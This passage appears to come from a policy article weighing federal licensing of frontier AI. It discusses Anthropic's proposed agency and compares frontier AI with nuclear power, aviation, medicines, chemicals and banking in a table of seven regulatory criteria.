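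A rule that a company wants can still be a good one. Aircraft makers wanted federal regulation in the 1920s, and passengers benefited from it. One useful test is how much a proposal would burden the company behind it. Anthropic's own models would be among the first examined by the agency it proposes, and Amodei says the company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety. But a general slowdown would hurt a leading developer less than a rival trying to catch up.

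CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's October draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other developers had done, but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### The industries against the seven criteria

Frontier AI is closest to banking in how harm could spread and to nuclear power in the 1950s in how little officials can measure, but no older industry matches it on every criterion. The table compares frontier AI, as a source of systemic economic risk, with each industry, using rough judgements of how far each meets the criteria.

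| Criterion | Nuclear power | Aviation | Medicines | Chemicals | Banking | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses exceed the firm's means | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Matches nuclear power and banking in the worst cases |
| Harm spreads to outsiders | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Matches banking; differs from aviation and medicines |
| The firm may escape responsibility | No, the owner is liable up to a cap | Rarely | Often, if side effects are hard to trace | Rarely | Often, for losses outside the bank | Matches medicines and banking |
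| Damage is too fast or too lasting to correct | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a panic | Disputed: many users can switch models, but perhaps not all at once |
| The state can tell safe from unsafe | Partly, and hardly at all in the 1950s | Mostly | Mostly | Partly, from quantities | Partly | Differs from aviation and medicines; matches early nuclear power |
| Cheaper measures do not suffice | Untested, as strict control came first | Yes | Yes, after the 1906 law failed | Yes, but most rules stop short of a licence | Yes, after 2008 | Disputed: few governments have seriously tried resilience |
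| Benefits exceed costs | Disputed | Probably | Disputed | Unclear | Probably | Disputed: AI has no record of crises to measure against |
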